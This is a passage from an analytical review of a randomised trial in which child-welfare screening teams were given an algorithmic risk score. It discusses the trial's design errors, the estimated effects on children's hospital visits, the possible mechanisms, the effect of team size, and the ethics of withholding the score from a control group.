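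Families are hard to randomise when children move between households. The researchers randomly assigned mothers and gave their children the same status, but the organisation running the software made mistakes. It overwrote the status of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded, and moved another 80 from the control group to the group with scores. It also began randomising siblings without a listed mother one at a time and putting them all in the group with scores if any one of them was assigned to it. Three siblings therefore had only a one-in-eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) of being placed in the control group. The researchers corrected for this by adjusting for the number of siblings.

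The final sample had 4,681 children from 2,832 reports. It excluded emergencies that workers investigated before the software could produce a score, so the trial did not measure the tool's effect on the most urgent cases. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available. As in the chemical-plant experiment, the comparison measures the effect of offering the tool, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

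The same workers handled families with and without a visible score, so spillover is possible, as in the bail and dispatch trials. Grimon and Mills found no sign of it, though their estimates are imprecise. They argue that any learning from the scores would make the tool look less useful than it is. But workers who are used to the score may also search a family's history less carefully when the score is missing, which would make the tool look more useful than it is.

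### Decisions and outcomes for children

The table uses the 2026 results. The intervals are approximate and come from the published standard errors. Hospital visits exclude the first 30 days after the report, when an investigation might itself lead to a doctor's visit.

| Per 100 children | Without the score | Change with access to the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated after the first report | about 30 | +0.1 | −4.0 to +4.2 |
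| High-priority hospital visits | 54.3 | −6.9 | −15.3 to +1.5 |
| Hospital visits for injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 |
| Hospital visits related to drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −3.4 | −6.9 to +0.1 |
| Hospital visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 to +0.5 |
| Children reported again | 61.2 | −1.8 | −5.7 to +2.1 |
| Children placed in foster care | 3.5 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.7 |

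No single row shows a clear effect. The researchers' main result comes from a "harm index", the average of six kinds of hospital visit, each put on a common scale. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.050 standard deviations (95% interval 0.001 to 0.099, p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not.

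A few children account for much of this. About 1.5% of the control group (roughly 31 children) fell in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6% (roughly 16) of the children whose teams had the score (p = 0.004). The most extreme value was 29 standard deviations above the average. In a control group of about 2,100, one such child would raise the average by 0.014 standard deviations, more than a quarter of the estimated effect.

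Outliers do not invalidate the result. When the researchers repeatedly reshuffled which families had access, a difference this large appeared only about 4% of the time. But the size of the effect is uncertain. If the index counts only whether a child had each kind of visit, rather than how many, the estimated reduction is 0.038 and no longer statistically significant.

The estimates also depend on choices that the researchers had not fixed in advance. In the January 2025 version, Grimon and Mills used 3,431 children from the trial's first year and an index of five kinds of visit. They reported reductions of 0.061 in the index and 29% in injury visits, both significant at the 5% level. They sensibly left out later families because those families' hospital records covered only a few months before every family's score became available. The revision includes everyone and adds visits related to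 drugs or alcohol. The reduction in injury visits is now 21% (p = 0.068), but the 2026 abstract gives this figure without indicating its uncertainty.

The evidence on fairness weakened more. The 2025 version reported strong combined evidence (p < 0.001) that the tool had narrowed gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. Grimon and Mills now attribute that result to a software error, and none of the reductions is statistically significant.

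They also report that access to the tool removed a large racial gap in investigations of children with low scores. Among control-group children with below-median scores, Black children were about 43 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children, according to the regression table (the text gives 60). The gap almost vanished with the tool (p = 0.03). But the sample had only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The preregistered analysis, which uses the full 1–20 scale, found no significant change.

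### Using the score without following it

Teams with the score did not investigate more high-scoring children than teams without it. In both groups, the chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score. A researcher who had measured only agreement with the algorithm might have concluded that the teams ignored it.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the current allegation often matters more than the family's past, and that another investigation may add little for families the agency already knows well. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year. An earlier draft reported that the tool made teams slightly less inclined to investigate children with high scores (p = 0.098). The pattern disappeared when the researchers removed 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings that did not use the tool.

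They think the teams instead chose better on other grounds. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.060 lower when the team had the score (standard error 0.033), which suggests that teams passed over fewer children in danger. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group. Investigators did not normally see the score, so it probably did not make them search harder.

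Better choices reduce harm only if investigations help. Only 30% of children were investigated after the first report. If the tool had no effect on the others, a reduction of 0.050 standard deviations across the whole sample requires each investigation to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm on average (0.050 ÷ 0.30). That is possible if teams found children in serious danger, but it would be a large effect for an investigation. The calculation ignores later reports, which gave teams another chance to act for 42% of the children during the trial.

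The proposed mechanism is that a summary of the family's past freed the team to think about what had changed. In their notes, teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039). This evidence is weak because the researchers chose the word lists after other methods of analysing the text had revealed no clear pattern. For the revision, they also trained a language model to sort the notes into topics, but the topics predicted whether a team had seen the score only slightly better than guessing.

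The benefit was also concentrated in complex cases. Access lowered the harm index by about 0.32 for the 16% of children with a relevant hospital visit in the six months before the report, but the estimated effect was almost zero for the rest. This fits the idea that the tool helps most when there is a lot to consider, but children with few hospital visits also have less room to improve.

It is still unclear whether teams needed the score itself or only a reminder to consider the family's history. In 11% of the cases assigned to have a score, the team tried to look it up and failed, and those children did no better than the control group. This suggests seeing a score mattered, but any number might have prompted the same discussion. Adding a group of families for whom teams received only a written reminder would help answer this.

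### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial could not include an algorithm-only arm, because the law requires investigating some children with low scores and rules out investigating some with high scores. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened in the control group if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

When the team and this rule agreed, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. When only the team investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. When only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits. Even with the assumption in its favour, the algorithm did no better than teams with the score for any benefit the researchers considered realistic. However, the difference was not statistically significant, so the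 data do not firmly support the abstract's claim that people and algorithm together would outperform automation.

### Larger and smaller teams

Most teams had four to six members, and the number varied from day to day. Grimon and Mills used this variation to test whether larger teams benefited more from the tool. The estimates for the harm index suggest that they did, but are too imprecise to distinguish one team size from another. For some disadvantaged groups of children, the tool seemed to reduce harm more when the team was larger. Grimon and Mills connect this to Chiang and colleagues' finding that groups were fairer than individuals, although the groups were fairer on only one of three main measures.

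The trial randomised which families had a score but not the size of the team, so it allows a fair comparison between families with and without a score at each team size, but not between team sizes. Suppose teams of four meet on busy days and spend 12 minutes on each report, while teams of six meet on quiet days and spend 25. If the score helps only when there is time to discuss it, the tool will appear to work better with six people, even though the extra time is what makes the difference. Larger teams are also more likely to include an especially experienced member. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the month and the unit, which would not remove such differences, and they caution that team size may not be as good as random.

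They also acknowledge that they cannot compare groups with individuals, because nobody decided alone. A trend between four and six members is a poor guide to how one person would decide, because adding a second person introduces discussion and shared responsibility. The laboratory comparisons of solo and paired work show that this can help or hurt.

An agency could randomly choose each morning whether teams have four or six members. Testing decisions made by one person is harder because state law requires a team. Researchers could instead have workers judge closed cases, randomly assigning the workers to decide alone or together, and with or without the score. That would isolate the effect of the group, but the workers wouldn't face the pressure of having a real child's safety at stake.

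### Where the researchers expect the result to hold

Grimon and Mills expect similar results where professionals make informed judgements from unreliable information and large mistakes are especially costly. In their model, workers combine what they have learned about a child, called the signal, with the average risk for all children:

- estimated risk = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × signal
- γ = variance of true risk ÷ (variance of true risk + variance of the noise in the signal)

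Suppose the average risk is 10 and both variances are 16. Then γ is 0.5, and a child with a signal of 18 gets an estimate of 14. If the tool reduces the variance of the noise to 4, γ rises to 0.8 and the estimate rises to 16.4. The variance of the workers' errors falls by 60%, from 8 to 3.2. In the model, only underestimates harm the child, and the harm is proportional to the square of the error, so expected harm also falls by 60%.

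The model shows how a score can help even if no one follows it, but it assumes that the tool reduces noise. It can't be used to identify the agencies where that will happen, and it leaves out scores that mislead a whole team in the same direction. It also omits the harm an unnecessary investigation can do to a child, although Grimon and Mills say such investigations can be intrusive and traumatic.

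The researchers think it may have mattered that workers had information the algorithm lacked and that they decided in groups. They also suggest that giving an algorithm less data can help people use it well. The trial tested neither idea, because every team had the same version of the tool. The county is also 92% white and richer than average, and it investigates 30% of reports, compared with about 50% nationally.

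A second trial produced benefits in a different way. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo randomised supervisors' access to a risk score in Northampton County, with 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Access increased foster-care placements and services for children at the highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. In Colorado, teams did not do more for children with high scores, and repeat reports did not clearly fall. Together the trials make it more plausible that such scores can help children. The agencies and the decisions also differed, so the trials do not show whether supervisors followed the score more closely because they were not deciding as a team.

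### What nobody could see in the meeting

The Colorado notes record a team's discussion but not each member's thoughts, so researchers cannot tell from them who looked at the score, who had already decided, or whether a junior worker kept quiet after a supervisor read out a low number. To measure whether the discussion corrected mistakes or spread them, researchers would also need each member's private judgement from before the score appeared. They could collect these judgements for a random sample of cases, but asking for them might change the discussion.

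The trial also cannot show how teams respond to a rare but serious error. Suppose missing records give one child in 1,000 a dangerously low score. About 2,600 children in the trial had a score available, so only two or three would be affected. The average outcome could improve while those children came to harm, and there would be too few to tell whether teams usually caught the mistake. Planting false scores in live cases would be indefensible, so researchers would have to test this with closed cases or simulations. Seventeen months is too short to learn whether workers gradually lose skill, and Grimon and Mills call for longer studies.

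### The ethics of withholding a score

If the results are right, some children in the control group suffered harm that the tool could have prevented. Withholding it was easier to justify before the trial, because nobody knew whether it would help. The score might instead have distracted teams from the allegation, or led them to investigate more families from groups the agency already watched closely. Grimon and Mills report that such concerns contributed to similar tools being abandoned or publicly criticised in Oregon and Pennsylvania. Giving the tool to everyone would have exposed every family to those risks without producing reliable evidence about them.

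Consent is a harder problem. A patient can usually decline to join a drug trial, but asking a family to join this one would reveal that somebody had reported them and might warn an abusive parent. The ethics boards at both researchers' universities approved their analysis, but that is not the same as consent from the people affected. An agency could at least announce a trial publicly and consult parents and former foster children about its design.

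Researchers can also agree in advance to stop the trial if one group does much worse. This rule is of limited use in child protection, because serious harm is rare and hospital records take time to arrive. In *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making*, Grimon and Mills presented preliminary results halfway through the trial, but these concerned the teams' decisions. Decisions can be counted quickly, but the overall rate of investigation never clearly changed, so monitoring it would not have shown whether children were benefiting or being harmed.

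The county made the score available for all families when the trial ended. An agency already committed to adopting a tool could introduce it in randomly chosen offices first and in the others later. No office would then deny some families help that it gave to others, and workers without the tool would have no scores to learn from. The estimates would be less precise, however, because a county with three or four teams has very few units to randomise.
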